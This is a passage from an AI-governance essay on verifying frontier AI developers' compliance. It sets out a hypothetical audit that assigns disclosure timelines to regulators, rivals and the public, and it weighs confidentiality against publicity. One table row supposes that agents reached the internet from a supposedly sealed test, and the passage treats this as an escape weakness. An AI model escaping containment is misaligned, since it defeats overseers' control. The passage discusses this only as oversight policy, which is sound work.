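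Competitors will rely on a short report only if they trust the method behind it. They can examine the equipment and software without seeing any developer's data, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping this infrastructure open and the test content secret. According to Amodo, the company Lucid Computing is operating a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests can show competitors how reliable a "pass" is before they have to depend on one.

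### One audit and three audiences

A hypothetical audit shows how these designs could fit together. Five developers operate under a law that limits each to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute a week. Meters record the compute continuously, and inspectors visit every developer each quarter with the same list of questions. The table lists the inspectors' four findings at one developer, Developer A.

| Finding | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
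|---|---|---|---|
| Training used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the past week | The exact figure when the week ends | "Within the limit", two days later | The same notice at the same time |
| An unreleased model can break into well-defended networks | Full results within 24 hours | Nothing before the public summary | A summary when the model comes out, or after 12 months if it doesn't |
| Agents can reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test | Full details within 24 hours | The weakness and its repair within three days, without Developer A's name | The weakness after 30 days and the name after 90 |
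| Developer A skipped a biological test that its safety framework promises | The evidence immediately | "Did not follow its framework", after Developer A has had 14 days to reply | The same notice at the same time, with the reply |

If Developer A exceeded the limit at the start of a week, its rivals would know within nine days, whereas it could take about 15 weeks if they had to wait for a quarterly visit and then two weeks for a report. Nobody yet knows whether nine days is short enough for real developers, but the weekly notice reveals little about Developer A, only that its compute was below a limit everyone knows.

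The regulator waits longer before telling rivals about the hacking capability, to avoid encouraging imitation, but it may still have to warn people who could be harmed. For example, if the model found a flaw in widely used software, the regulator should tell the software's maker at once, without explaining who or what found it. The secrecy will also end early if the regulator visibly delays the model's release, as American officials did with GPT-5.6.

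Other developers get the warning about the sealed test quickly because their own tests may have the same weakness. They have a one-in-four chance of guessing whose test it was. The regulator could make this harder to guess by combining several warnings in a monthly bulletin, but when a weakness lets agents escape, three days' warning matters more than keeping the developer anonymous.

The missing biological test concerns conduct, so Developer A's name appears with it. The 14 days give the company a chance to correct a mistake but are too short for it to wait for the public to lose interest. All notices to competitors come from the regulator and contain no prices, customers or release dates, which keeps the competition risk low.

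### The case for more publicity

Critics can object that such an arrangement protects developers from the people their models may harm. A company can describe almost any embarrassing fact as a trade secret, and a regulator that works with it every week may come to agree. Publicity can also improve the conduct of companies that weren't punished. The American workplaces and paper mills described earlier improved after a regulator publicly punished someone else, and a confidential settlement probably would not have had that effect.

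The usual argument for keeping audit findings private is that the public doesn't need most of what auditors see. Someone who wants to know whether a developer kept its promises has little use for its training code, while a competitor or a hostile government could use the code immediately. Developers may also show auditors more if they know it will stay private. These are good reasons to hide technical details, but they do little to justify hiding that a company skipped a test or broke a limit. In the hypothetical audit, the public therefore learns about violations when competitors do.

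Each redaction could also have an end date, after which the regulator publishes the passage unless the developer shows that publishing it would still do harm. AI methods change fast, so a year or two would be enough for many technical details. A description of how to make a biological weapon should stay secret much longer, though the reason is safety rather than competition.

Neither reply helps if the regulator is protecting a developer or misusing what it knows. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Redactions could also require several approvals. An independent reviewer with access to the full text would have to agree to any redaction the developer and regulator wanted, and would publish how many it had allowed and refused. Legislators and courts should also be able to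 read the complete file, even though each additional reader makes a leak to competitors slightly more likely.
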